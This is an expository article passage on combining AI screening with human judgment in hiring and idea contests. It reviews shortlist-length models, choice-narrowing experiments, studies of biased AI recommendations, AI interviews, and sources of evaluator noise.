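Together they find Rosa with probability 0.599, compared with 0.571 for either alone. The gain is less than three percentage points, but it occurs even though neither is better than the other.

Compared with an AI that decides alone, the manager changes the outcome in two ways. With probability 0.200, the AI ranks Rosa second and the manager picks her, and with probability 0.172, the AI ranks her first and he picks the other person. He corrects slightly more mistakes than he introduces because his own ranking also tends to be correct. This depends on his errors being independent of the AI's. If he made exactly the same mistakes as the AI, he would never correct any, and the pair would score 0.571 again.

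### What happens if the manager starts from the AI's order

A manager who sees the AI's list in order may not form his own ranking. Donahue and her co-authors model this anchoring by assuming that the manager's ranking varies randomly around a mixture of the true order and the AI's order. The weight on the AI's order runs from 0, where he ignores the AI, to 1, where he takes the AI's order for the truth and adds his own errors to it.

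At a weight of 1, the manager prefers the AI's first choice to its second with probability 0.667, whoever these people are. The AI puts Rosa first with probability 0.571 and second with probability 0.286, so the chance that she gets the job is

0.571 × 0.667 + 0.286 × 0.333 = 0.476

This is well below the 0.571 that the AI would score if the manager always took its first choice. The manager now rescues Rosa with probability 0.095 and spoils her chances with probability 0.190, because he no longer adds information but still makes errors. Donahue and colleagues prove that at full weight the pair always does worse than the AI alone, for any k below n and however accurate the manager is.

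Most managers presumably fall somewhere between ignoring the AI and copying it. In the example with Rosa, giving the AI's order a weight of only a quarter brings the pair down to 0.570, which removes the gain. In simulations with five options, Donahue and colleagues found that some gain remained if the weight was small or the shortlist was short. This suggests that the AI should pass on fewer options the more the manager relies on its order, and only one in the extreme case. An employer who wants a longer shortlist could try to lower the weight, for instance by showing the options in random order and without scores.

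### How long the shortlist should be

With five applicants and the same accuracy as before, the Mallows formula gives a result for every possible shortlist length. The AI and the manager again make independent errors.

| k | Best applicant reaches the shortlist | Manager then picks her | She gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI decides) | 0.516 | 1 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.730 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 0.903 | 0.615 | 0.555 |
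| 4 | 0.968 | 0.553 | 0.535 |
| 5 (no screen) | 1 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

A shortlist of two is best, and three is almost as good. The values in the middle of the table are fairly similar, so an employer in this position would lose little by getting k slightly wrong.

When one party is more accurate than the other, the result depends on which one chooses last. With three applicants and a shortlist of two, suppose that one party alone would find Rosa with probability 0.641 and the other with probability 0.571. If the manager is the better one, the pair finds her with probability 0.644, slightly more often than he would alone. If the AI is the better one, the pair finds her with probability 0.623, less often than the AI would alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that with three options and a shortlist of two, the pair always does better when the more accurate party goes last. Once the AI puts Rosa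 in its top two nearly every time, improving it further barely helps, while any improvement in the manager directly improves the final choice. The pair can therefore beat the manager alone even when the AI is moderately worse than he is, but it can beat the AI alone only when the manager is almost as accurate as the AI.

This is a decent argument for the usual design in hiring. A manager who has interviewed the candidates knows more about them than a system that has read their résumés, so the better-informed party goes last. The argument is weaker for an idea contest, where the jury often reads the same text as the AI. If the AI judges that text better, a jury that picks from its shortlist may make the outcome worse.

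A firm with a very good manager has reason not to screen applicants with AI. Suppose the manager alone would find the best of five applicants 80% of the time, and the AI only 52% of the time, as in the table. If the AI cut the list to two, he would find the best applicant 69% of the time, and with a shortlist of four, 79%. Screening saves time but lowers the quality of his choice, whatever the value of k.

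Real shortlists are much longer than two. In the hiring records of eight US technology companies, a typical job posting drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the first screening, 7 passed the first interview and 2 received offers. In the Mallows model, the chance that the AI ranks the best of n applicants in its top k is (1 − q^k) / (1 − q^n), where q = e^(−φ). With n = 600, a weak AI that would rank the best applicant first only 5% of the time (q = 0.95) would still put her in its top 10 in 40% of searches, in its top 30 in 79%, and in its top 60 in 95%. Passing on 60 applicants instead of 30 would cut false rejections of the best applicant from 21% to 5% and add one hour of reading.

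These figures probably overstate the benefit of longer shortlists, because errors in the Mallows model are random and large ones are rare. A screen that marks down career gaps can rank the same excellent applicant 400th every time, and raising k from 30 to 60 would still leave her out. Before extending the shortlist, it would help an employer to find out whether the good applicants the screen misses rank just below the cut-off or far below it.

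The model is also too strict about a manager who confuses the best applicant with the second best, since among 600 applicants the second best is usually nearly as good and the mistake loses almost nothing. An employer who wants a very good person should worry more about whether the shortlist is strong than about whom the manager picks from it.

### Experiments that limit people's options

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-stage design on 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. The map was a grid of 100 squares. At each step the fire spread at random, and the player chose one burning square to put out. An AI that had learned the game scored every burning square, and the system greyed out the low-scoring ones so that the player couldn't choose them.

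The number of squares on offer varied from step to step. The system rescaled the AI's scores to run from 0 to 1 and offered every square whose score was within a distance ε of the top score:

offer option i if score(i) + small random boost ≥ top score − ε

With ε at 0, the player can choose almost nothing but the AI's top-scoring square, and with ε at 1 the player can choose any burning square. The random boost makes results change smoothly with ε, which makes it easier to search for the best value. If a hiring screen used this rule with ε at 0.1, applicants scoring 0.92, 0.90, 0.87 and 0.60 would give a shortlist of three, while applicants scoring 0.92, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 would give a shortlist of one. The length of the list depends on how close the other scores are to the top one, which would not be the case with a fixed number of places or a minimum score.

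The best values of ε were around 0.1. Measured by the number of squares that caught fire, players with the best setting did 29.65% better than people playing without help, which means roughly 30% less forest lost, and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. Since the range of settings includes both "the AI decides" and "the player decides", a well-tuned system should never do worse on average than the better of the two. In the experiment, the best setting was in between, and the gain over the AI was real but small.

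The AI in the game was far better than the players, and in Donahue's model a gain is very unlikely in that situation. The varying length of the list probably explains the difference. In the model, the AI always passes on two options, even when it has good reason to be sure. In the game, the AI in effect decided the clear cases by itself and left the player the close ones, where a wrong choice did little harm and noticing something extra could help.

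Applying the rule to hiring requires scores whose differences are meaningful, and a language model's grades may not meet that requirement.

Feedback was also easier to get in the game than it is in hiring. Every game ended with a count of surviving squares, so the researchers could run 16,000 games and see which ε worked best. An employer sees results only for the people it hires, so it has no comparable way to tune its k. A poor move in the game loses a few trees and the player gets another turn, whereas a rejected applicant is gone and has a personal stake in the outcome. The researchers call it a toy game. It is good evidence that limiting people's options can help them even when they are much weaker than the AI, but it provides no evidence that 30 out of 600 is the right number.

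An earlier experiment tested whether the limit should be binding. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 people label blurred photographs with one of 16 categories, such as an animal or a vehicle. People alone were right 76% of the time and the AI alone about 85% of the time. The AI narrowed the 16 labels to a set by conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to find a threshold at which the set contains the right answer a chosen share of the time.

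Some participants had to choose from the AI's set of labels. Others could also choose "Other" and pick a label outside it, which should help when the AI has dropped the right answer. Participants who had to choose from the set did better across all the competitive settings. Those who could leave the set found some right answers that the AI had dropped, but more often they got it wrong even though the right answer was in the set.

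For a hiring manager this looks like an argument against letting him reopen rejected applications, but I would be wary of it.

The photographs had right answers that the AI found more often than people did. It is much less certain that résumé screens are better than the managers who use them, and a manager who reopens an application usually has a reason the AI didn't have, such as a colleague's recommendation.

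### Measuring the false rejections

Average accuracy can rise even when some people do worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) measured this harm with the same kind of photographs in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, counting the cases in which a person had the right answer without help but the AI's set left it out. Every setting that narrowed the options caused some of this harm, and the settings with the highest average accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on such cases.

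Their remedy is to first set a limit on how often the AI may remove an answer that a person would have got right. The designer collects cases that people have judged without help, counts how often each cut-off would have removed a person's correct answer, and allows only cut-offs that stay under the limit.

An employer could apply the same idea without hiring anyone, using old vacancies for which a manager read every application. It would run the screen over those applications and count how many of the hires who worked out well would have missed the shortlist at k = 10, 30 or 60. If one in five would have missed it at 30 but only one in fifty at 60, the employer has a reason to choose 60. This test can't count good applicants whom the managers also overlooked, but it is still much better than picking 30 because 30 feels manageable.

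### Which options belong on the shortlist

The AI's top k options are not always the best shortlist for a given person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options, adapted here to applicants. The AI correctly estimates that A has a 40% chance of being the best, B 35% and C 25%. The manager never confuses B with C. But when B or C is the best, he wrongly picks A 40% of the time, and when A is the best, he is only guessing.

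If the manager sees all three options, he finds the best one 49% of the time, and no shortlist of the AI's top one or two does better. The best shortlist is B and C, which leaves out the AI's favourite. With that shortlist, he is right whenever B or C is the best option, which is 60% of the time.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case when there are many options. De Toni and colleagues offer a simple method that builds the set one option at a time, each time adding the option that most improves the predicted result. On the most heavily blurred photographs, people alone were right 60% of the time and the AI alone 79%. People choosing from the best of the standard sets were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the new method's sets. The tests simulated people using a table of real people's mistakes, and the method had access to the same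 table. The advantage would probably be smaller with real people, whose mistakes a designer can only estimate.

Song and colleagues prove that when only the best option counts, the most helpful AI is one whose underlying order has the best option first and all the others in reverse. In the example with Rosa, Sam and Tom, an AI with the underlying order Rosa, Tom, Sam raises the pair's score from 0.599 to 0.626, because it more often gives the manager a choice between Rosa and Tom, which is an easier comparison. But Tom, the weakest of the three, then gets the job 18% of the time instead of 12%, and for most employers that harm outweighs the gain.

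Both results show that a shortlist is useful to the extent that the person can tell its members apart, which an AI that scores each applicant separately doesn't take into account. But neither result should be applied directly to hiring. Leaving A out because the manager is bad at judging people like her would be hard to defend to A, and it would be better to find a manager who can judge her.

### When the AI and the manager share criteria

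Anchoring can make the manager's errors correlate with the AI's. Their errors can also correlate when he never sees the AI's ranking, because both assess the same résumé on the same criteria. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) studies how this correlation affects a common diversity policy, in which the screen passes equal numbers of men and women to the manager.

In the model, every applicant has a true quality, a score from the screen and a score from the manager. Each follows a bell curve that is the same for men and women. The correlation between the two scores, θ, measures how similar the screen's and the manager's criteria are. The screen shortlists equal numbers of men and women, and the manager then hires everyone above a single bar, regardless of gender.

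Suppose women are 30% of the applicants. To fill half the shortlist with women, the screen has to set a lower cut-off for them, so the women on the shortlist have lower screening scores on average than the men. If θ is 0, the manager's scores are unrelated to the screen's, and half of the hires are women. If θ is 1, the manager gives the same scores as the screen, rejects the women who were shortlisted only because of the lower cut-off, and ends up with 30% women, as if there had been no policy. In between, the more similar the two sets of criteria, the less the balanced shortlist raises the share of women hired. The manager in this model is unbiased, so a firm where women are a smaller share of hires than of the shortlist can't conclude from that alone that its managers discriminate.

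Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated how closely screening decisions match managers' decisions, using records of about 799,000 applicants to 3,608 postings at the eight technology companies whose typical funnel ran from 233 applicants to 2 offers. The records contained only pass or fail decisions, so the researchers trained one model to predict the screening decisions and another to predict the managers' decisions. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. It was higher in finance and accounting (0.49) and in engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), probably because a résumé shows hard skills more clearly than soft ones.

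| | Women among applicants | Women on a balanced shortlist | Women among those the manager passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs with a minority of women applicants | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |

The figures in the last column are estimates from the model, since the companies didn't run the policy. The correlation is also uncertain. Both prediction models used the same résumés and job descriptions, and the one for managers was only moderately accurate, ranking a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 68% of the time. The managers' model also leaves out what they learned only in the interview, so the true correlation may well be lower than 0.43, and the policy somewhat more effective.

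Similar criteria also lower the quality of hires, for the same reason that independent errors helped Rosa. If the screen and the manager each predict performance as well as before but agree with each other more, the manager's opinion adds less information to the screen's result. Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove this for a wide range of cases. An employer choosing between two equally accurate screens should therefore pick the one that agrees less with its managers.

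They also propose a screen built to differ from the manager. It predicts how the manager will score each applicant, and fills the balanced shortlist with men and women whose predicted scores are close, so that the women on it have a real chance at the next stage. In their simulations, this led to more women being hired than any other rule they tried, with little loss of quality. But they had to invent the quality scores because the records didn't include job performance, and they assumed managers wouldn't change their behaviour in response to the policy.

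Most employers' practices encourage AI screens that share their managers' blind spots. Companies usually train screens on their recruiters' past decisions, and many managers expect the AI to choose as they would. If a firm judges its screen by how often managers approve of the shortlist, the screen will gradually come to share more of those blind spots, and approval will rise as the screen becomes less useful as a second opinion.

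## How the AI's output steers the person who chooses

The manager can receive the same 30 names from an AI screen in several forms, and the form affects how much he has to work out himself.

| What the manager gets | What he still has to judge |
|---|---|
| A bare list of 30 names | How the 30 compare with each other. He knows only that the screen preferred them to the other 570. |
| A ranked list | Whether the order is right, and whether first place is far ahead of second or almost level |
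| Scores | What the score measures, and whether 0.91 is really better than 0.88 |
| A written rationale | Whether the reasons are true, and whether they matter for the job |
| Full transcripts or recordings | Nearly everything, which takes time: thirty 40-minute interviews run to 20 hours |

Screening tools often supply several kinds of output at once. The AI interviewer of micro1, a recruitment platform, gives recruiters a rating for each skill, an overall score, and a link to the recording and transcript. According to *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), recruiters typically don't use the link and work from the ratings instead.

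### Biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when an AI's recommendations favour one race. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to White men and two to men from one other group, which was Black, Asian or Hispanic depending on the participant. To make these four about equally good, the researchers had 40 other people rate work histories beforehand and kept the ones with the closest ratings. The fifth résumé was an attention check that described experience for a different job. Anyone who passed the check by leaving it out had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

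The 16 jobs were well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, or badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. To make the moderate bias realistic, Wilson and colleagues ran three language models on the résumés and measured how often the models favoured White candidates. Some participants saw that bias and others saw the reverse. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

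The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and how often people picked a White majority, across 528 participants and 1,526 rounds.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
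| Moderate, against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI's recommendations were neutral or moderately biased, people's rates did not differ significantly from the AI's. People corrected for the bias only when it was severe, and then closed only a fifth to a third of the gap to an even split.

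The design made it easy to follow the AI. Under severe bias, the AI recommended two people from the favoured group and the participant had to pick three, so anyone who accepted both recommendations chose a majority from that group. The four real candidates were equally good, so accepting the recommendations did not lower the quality of the shortlist. Wilson and colleagues measured how people choose between equally good candidates when an AI favours one group. They did not test whether people would pick a clearly weaker candidate on its advice.

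Ties are common in real hiring, though. In one of the pools that Aka and colleagues studied, 12.5% of 34,493 applicants shared the highest possible résumé score.

The participants were online workers, not recruiters, and most had little or no hiring experience. Experience made no detectable difference to their choices, but a recruiter with an hour and a stake in the result might take more care than the participants, who had only four minutes and no stake.

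Participants' opinions of the AI only partly protected them from its influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to pick a White majority for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates. Among those who said the recommendations had not mattered to them, choices shifted by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the usual US stereotype, with White men recommended for the well-paid jobs and other men for the badly paid ones. When the bias was reversed, their choices shifted by 49.3%. These participants may have recognised and discounted the familiar bias but missed the unfamiliar one. That is worrying because a model can pick up preferences that match no stereotype people are looking out for.

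Earlier findings were mixed on whether people reduce an AI's bias or add to it. In Peng and colleagues' 2022 Hybrid Hiring study, people matched written biographies to occupations with help from text classifiers. Better classifiers made people more accurate, but some classifiers reduced the bias in people's choices and others increased it. The cause is hard to isolate because these were real classifiers that differed in several ways at once. Wilson and colleagues set the bias themselves, so they could show that people's choices shifted with it in both directions.

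### A ranked list of five

Wilkens, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) had 139 people with hiring experience each fill two hospital jobs, chief radiologist and medical technical assistant, for a total of 278 decisions, according to ZME Science. For each job, a simulated AI tool gave them a ranked list of five qualified candidates, with women in second and fourth place. The man in first place and the woman in second were almost equally qualified.

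Participants' odds of choosing a woman rose by 154% when the tool gave explanations that mentioned diversity, by 308% when the employer had explicit diversity guidelines, and by 437% when the job was chief radiologist rather than assistant.

These increases are large, but smaller than they sound, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of participants would otherwise have chosen a woman. A 154% increase would raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.635, which is a chance of 39%. The guidelines would raise the chance to about 50%, and the senior job would raise it to 57%.

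According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Research by Uta Wilkens and Immanuel Lutzeyer honored* (2025), the study shows that a reliable AI tool is not enough by itself to promote diversity, which is a fair reading. The experiment also shows that a ranking's influence depends on its context, including rules that have nothing to do with the AI. But it can't show how much being ranked first helped the man, because every participant saw the same order. Measuring that would take a second group who saw the top two candidates swapped. Participants who read the diversity guidelines may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, which would inflate the guidelines' effect.

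### Recommendations with and without reasons

The MIT Solve experiment tested whether a written rationale changes how people use a recommendation. Entries had to meet five criteria. Three were close to factual: whether the idea had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge question and relied on technology. The organisation's screeners considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to justify an outside reviewer's time.

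GPT-4 estimated each entry's chance of meeting each criterion. The researchers set the pass mark at 75% because the organisers wanted to remove more than half of the entries, and 20 of the 48 passed. Each screener worked in two of the three conditions, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per entry. About 63 people screened each entry.

Screeners working alone passed 68% of entries, those who saw GPT-4's verdicts passed 62%, and those who also saw its reasons passed 57%. The table, calculated from Lane's results, shows how often screeners agreed with each kind of verdict.

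| GPT-4's verdict | People alone | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Fail on a criterion of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

GPT-4's reasons raised screeners' agreement with it only on verdicts based on opinion, by about 12 percentage points. One likely explanation is that a screener can check for a prototype by looking at the entry, so a paragraph about it adds little. Whether an entry deserves a reviewer's time is harder to check. A screener with two and a half minutes to decide may have no better argument than a fluent paragraph, even though GPT-4 generates its reasons by predicting text, just as it generates its verdicts.

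The 72 experts, who were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, followed the AI's rejections about as much as the 156 students and recent graduates did.

Lane and her co-authors also counted mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. When GPT-4 failed an entry on a factual criterion and gave reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. Screeners with about 2.7 times as many clicks had 33% higher odds of passing the entry. When GPT-4 failed an entry on opinion and gave no reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to agree with it. The researchers suggest that closer engagement goes with more critical use of the AI. But screeners chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with a verdict may have clicked more to find evidence for passing the entry.

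It is less clear whether the AI improved the choices. In supplementary analyses using outside judges' ratings, Lane found that screeners who saw only the AI's verdicts selected better entries than people working alone or people who also saw reasons. But in a later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that people in both AI conditions chose better than people working alone, and that adding reasons increased compliance with the AI without improving quality. They also warn that the reasons may lead people to reject more unconventional entries with high potential.

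iStart's press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* claims that AI systems that explain themselves may lead to worse decisions than those that only recommend. The earlier analysis supports this, but the later one supports only the milder claim that explanations don't help. The press report also describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, though most were students or recent graduates. The sample was 48 entries from one contest, so a small difference in quality between the two AI conditions would be hard to detect.

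### AI interviews as new information

GPT-4 read the same entries as the screeners, but an AI interview can give a recruiter information that isn't in the résumé. Aka and colleagues ran two experiments to measure the value of that information. (*Better Together* is an earlier version of their paper.) micro1's system questions the applicant for 30 to 40 minutes about the skills in the job description, asks follow-up questions and sets a short coding task for technical roles. It then rates each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior.

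In the first experiment, the researchers advertised four real technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. They randomly divided these 1,108 people between two types of recruiter. One type saw the résumé and an automatic score for how well its keywords matched the job, and the other also saw the AI interview report. Both drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager then interviewed every shortlisted applicant without knowing which type of recruiter had chosen them or what the AI had reported.

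Of the candidates recruiters picked with the report, 46% passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those picked without it. The difference is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the plausible range is about 1 to 34 points. Adjusting for résumé score, job, age and gender raises the estimate to 28.7 points. The report almost certainly helped, but 140 finalists are too few to tell whether it helped a little or a great deal.

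The recruiters with the report picked finalists whose résumé scores averaged 5.55 points lower than those of the other finalists. But 48% of their picks were rated Mid-level or better on every skill, compared with 23% of the others. The résumé score couldn't separate the strongest applicants because so many scored close to the maximum. The manager passed about 54% of the skilled finalists from each list, so the report seems to have worked by raising the share of skilled people on the shortlist.

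The second experiment added the AI interview to a normal hiring process for one junior software job with 34,493 applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 8,957 of them to ordinary résumé screening and invited the other 25,536 to the AI interview. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group, and 19 from the AI group passed the manager's interview, compared with 12 from the résumé group. This gap of 20.0 percentage points has a standard error of 11.8, so by itself it could be chance. Recruiters also had a larger pool to choose from in the AI group, which could account for up to 4.5 points of the gap, according to the researchers' simulations. The result is most useful as support for the first experiment, which found a gap of similar size.

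The second experiment also shows that recruiters can use a label as a filter. The system marked applicants as having passed if they reached Mid-level on all three technical skills and met a few other conditions, and 287 did. Recruiters could shortlist any of the 25,536 applicants, including people who had skipped the interview, but they concentrated on those who had completed and passed it. The label effectively cut the pool to about one applicant in 90, although the researchers had not designed it as a filter.

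Since the recruiters seldom opened the transcripts, they relied on the AI's ratings being accurate. A senior developer who had not seen those ratings reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with the AI on 96.1% of 180 judgements. In all seven disagreements, the AI was more lenient. But the developer judged only whether the person had shown any skill at all. The pass label depends on the distinction between Junior and Mid-level, which nobody checked in this way.

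The interview was good at exposing unsupported skill claims on résumés. Among those who completed it, the AI rated about 21% Not Familiar with a required skill they had listed, and 7.5% Not Familiar with all three required skills despite listing them.

Both experiments involved junior technical jobs, where the method probably works best. Aka and colleagues tested this by predicting which past candidates at micro1 would pass the final interview, first from résumé scores and similar data, then with the AI ratings added. Adding the ratings increased how often the predictions ranked a candidate who passed above one who failed, from 62% to 79% for junior candidates and from 78% to 86% for others.

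The outcome throughout is success in an interview, not on the job, and a human technical interviewer may reward much the same things as a technical AI interview. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, which makes the AI interviewer.

### The applicants who dropped out

Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it. In the second experiment, the applicants who completed it spent a total of about 4,170 hours on it. Aka and colleagues estimate that the recruiters saved 78 hours, which is about one hour for every 53 hours the applicants spent.

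How the dropouts affect quality depends on who they were. Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to drop out than men, and more experienced applicants were also slightly more likely to drop out. But everything Aka and colleagues could observe explained less than 1% of the variation, so they checked LinkedIn profiles five months later. Of the people who had skipped the interview, 16.0% listed a new job, compared with 21.1% of those who took it and failed. The researchers take this as a sign that people who complete the interview are looking harder for work. If so, the employer mainly loses applicants who are less interested in finding a job.

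That explanation is plausible and the most convenient one for employers, but some of those who skipped the interview may have had good jobs already and seen no reason to spend 40 minutes talking to a machine. Many employers want to hire such people. A 2026 experiment by Avery and colleagues, cited by Aka and colleagues, is consistent with this. Among roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the number who continued by about 53%, and it deterred the best-qualified applicants and women most. Like falsely rejected applicants, those lost this way never reach the manager, but they also have no screening score, so an employer can't find them by checking scores near the cut-off.

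### Following too closely and ignoring good advice

The participants in Wilson's experiment followed the AI when they should have questioned it, but evaluators in Ghana made the opposite mistake. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports an experiment with a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Applicants wrote six short essays, and evaluators graded each from 1 to 5 against a detailed rubric. A total of 18 or more qualified an applicant for an in-person assessment day. The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three routes. In the first, the evaluators' grades counted. In the second, the evaluators entered a grade, then saw GPT-4's and could revise their own. In the third, GPT-4's grades counted.

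| | People alone | People assisted by GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 20.6% | 25.5% | 38.0% |
| Hired | 14.9% | 16.8% | 25.8% |

The last two columns add Awuah and colleagues' estimated effects to the rates for people alone. The gains are statistically clear when GPT-4 decides alone, but not when it assists a person.

GPT-4 passed many more people than the evaluators did, which explains some of its lead. But when the researchers compared only the 30 or so highest-graded applicants on each route, 57% of GPT-4's received an offer, compared with 31% of the evaluators'. The assessors on the day did not know which route each applicant had come through.

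The assisted evaluators saw GPT-4's grades but mostly disregarded them. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, their final grade still differed from it 80.6% of the time. They were much more willing to lower their grades to match GPT-4's than to raise them. Their final grade differed from GPT-4's 87% of the time when GPT-4's grade was higher than their first one, but only 45% of the time when it was lower.

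One cause was the applicants' own use of AI. A detection tool classified about 45% of the answers as machine-written. Evaluators increasingly marked these answers down, although the rubric did not tell them to, and overrode GPT-4 more often on them. For half of the assisted applications, GPT-4's grade came with an explanation. This made evaluators more likely to follow the grade, but only on answers that applicants had written themselves. Awuah and colleagues suggest that the explanations made it obvious that GPT-4 did not consider who had written the answer.

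The assessment day results suggest that GPT-4's grades were a better guide here than the evaluators' judgment, although the evaluators may have had a point, since a candidate who has a chatbot write the essays may care less about the job. Similarly, in older evidence on hiring tests, managers who overrode test scores hired people who left sooner.

Good AI can also make people careless. In an experiment described in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to a summary by the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

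The number of overrides doesn't show whether a manager is accepting too many of the AI's wrong verdicts or rejecting too many of its right ones. Suppose an AI gives pass or fail verdicts on 100 applications and 80 are right. If the manager overrides 20 at random, he will on average correct 4 mistakes and create 16, so the number of right decisions falls to 68. If he overrides exactly the 20 wrong verdicts, it rises to 100. His 20 overrides help only if more than 10 of the verdicts he changes were wrong. A manager who overrides 2 verdicts, both wrong, does more good than one who overrides 30, of which 14 were wrong.

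An employer could estimate this rate by sending a sample of the disputed applications to someone who knows neither verdict. This would take little work and be far more informative than a target such as "managers should override 5% of recommendations".

### Judging first, shuffling the list and hiding names

Several of Lane's screeners asked to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The Ghana evaluators did this, which protected their independence but may also have made them reluctant to change the grade they had already given. In the MIT Solve contest, where screeners could see the recommendation from the start, seeing it removed about two-fifths of the disagreement between people and GPT-4, compared with less than a fifth in Ghana. The tasks were very different and neither experiment tested the two orders against each other, so this evidence is only suggestive.

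Having the manager record a score before seeing the AI's makes most sense if the employer then uses both, either by averaging them or by sending large disagreements to a second person. Asking the manager to revise his own score, as in Ghana, takes extra time and mostly produces the original score again. If the AI is much worse than the manager, the average will be worse than his score alone, so the employer needs some idea of how good each is.

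The case for showing the shortlist in random order rests mainly on the theoretical result that a manager who starts from the AI's order can do worse than the AI alone. Wilson's experiment suggests that shuffling alone would not be enough, because her participants followed the AI's recommendations even when they saw only a mark on the recommended candidates and no ranking. An employer would also have to remove the marks and the scores. That has a drawback too, because the ratings helped the recruiters in Aka's first experiment.

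A better compromise may be to withhold the overall verdict but pass on facts the manager can't find on his own, such as a failed coding task. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researcher Alex Moehring says that people fail to allow for overlap between their own information and the AI's. A manager impressed by a candidate's degree may take a high AI score as a second reason to hire her, even though the degree is what raised the score. Moehring suggests building AI that focuses on what the person isn't already looking at. Parasurama and Ipeirotis reached a similar conclusion from their work on balanced shortlists. The findings on ideas also fit this approach. The AI could give reasons for factual verdicts, which people can check, but on matters of opinion it might do better to raise questions than to argue for a rejection.

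Wilson and colleagues tested one other remedy, an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone links a race with high or low status. Some participants took the test before they screened the résumés, and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first chose candidates who ran against the stereotype about 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The test may just have made participants think about race, an effect that might wear off in a recruiter who took it once a year.

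Hiding names from the manager would do little about a biased AI. If the AI favours White candidates, the manager passes on the bias in its recommendations whether or not he can see the names. Hiding names also keeps him from noticing that everyone recommended is White, and in a 2024 study that Wilson and colleagues cite, people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. The résumés in Wilson's experiment also signalled race through posts in groups such as a Black student union or a Mexican American heritage club. An employer who wants blind screening would have to remove names and all such clues before the AI reads the résumés, and have someone other than the manager count how many people from each group reach the shortlist.

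## Why people disagree in hiring and idea evaluation

Two managers who get the same 30 applications, with no scores or ranking from the AI system, will often want to hire different people. Part of the difference is noise, and part may be knowledge, for example if one manager has run a payroll team and notices something in an application that the other misses. An employer can't tell the two apart from the managers' choices alone, so it needs another way to separate them if it wants to reduce the noise without losing the knowledge.

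### The parts of noise

Suppose Maria rates three applicants 8, 7 and 5, while Jonas rates them 6, 5 and 3. They agree on the order, but Jonas is two points stricter. Recruiters can differ a lot in strictness, as those in *Hiring as Exploration* did. This does no harm if one manager picks the best of 30 applicants, because only his ranking counts, but if several recruiters each read part of the pile and pass everyone they rate above 6, an applicant's chances depend on who reads her application.

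Now suppose Jonas rates the same three people 5, 7 and 8 because he cares most about how clearly they write, while Maria cares most about payroll experience. Adjusting for how strict each of them is won't make their lists match, because they weigh the criteria differently.

Maria may also disagree with herself. If she rereads the pile in a month, she may give a 5 to an applicant she rated 7. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* cites research linking people's decisions to the weather, sports results and share prices, none of which has anything to do with an applicant.

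An employer can measure strictness by assigning applications at random and comparing recruiters' pass rates. It can measure differences in weighting by having several people rate the same applications, correcting for strictness, and seeing how much disagreement remains. Day-to-day variation is the hardest to measure, because one person has to rate the same application twice without recognising it.

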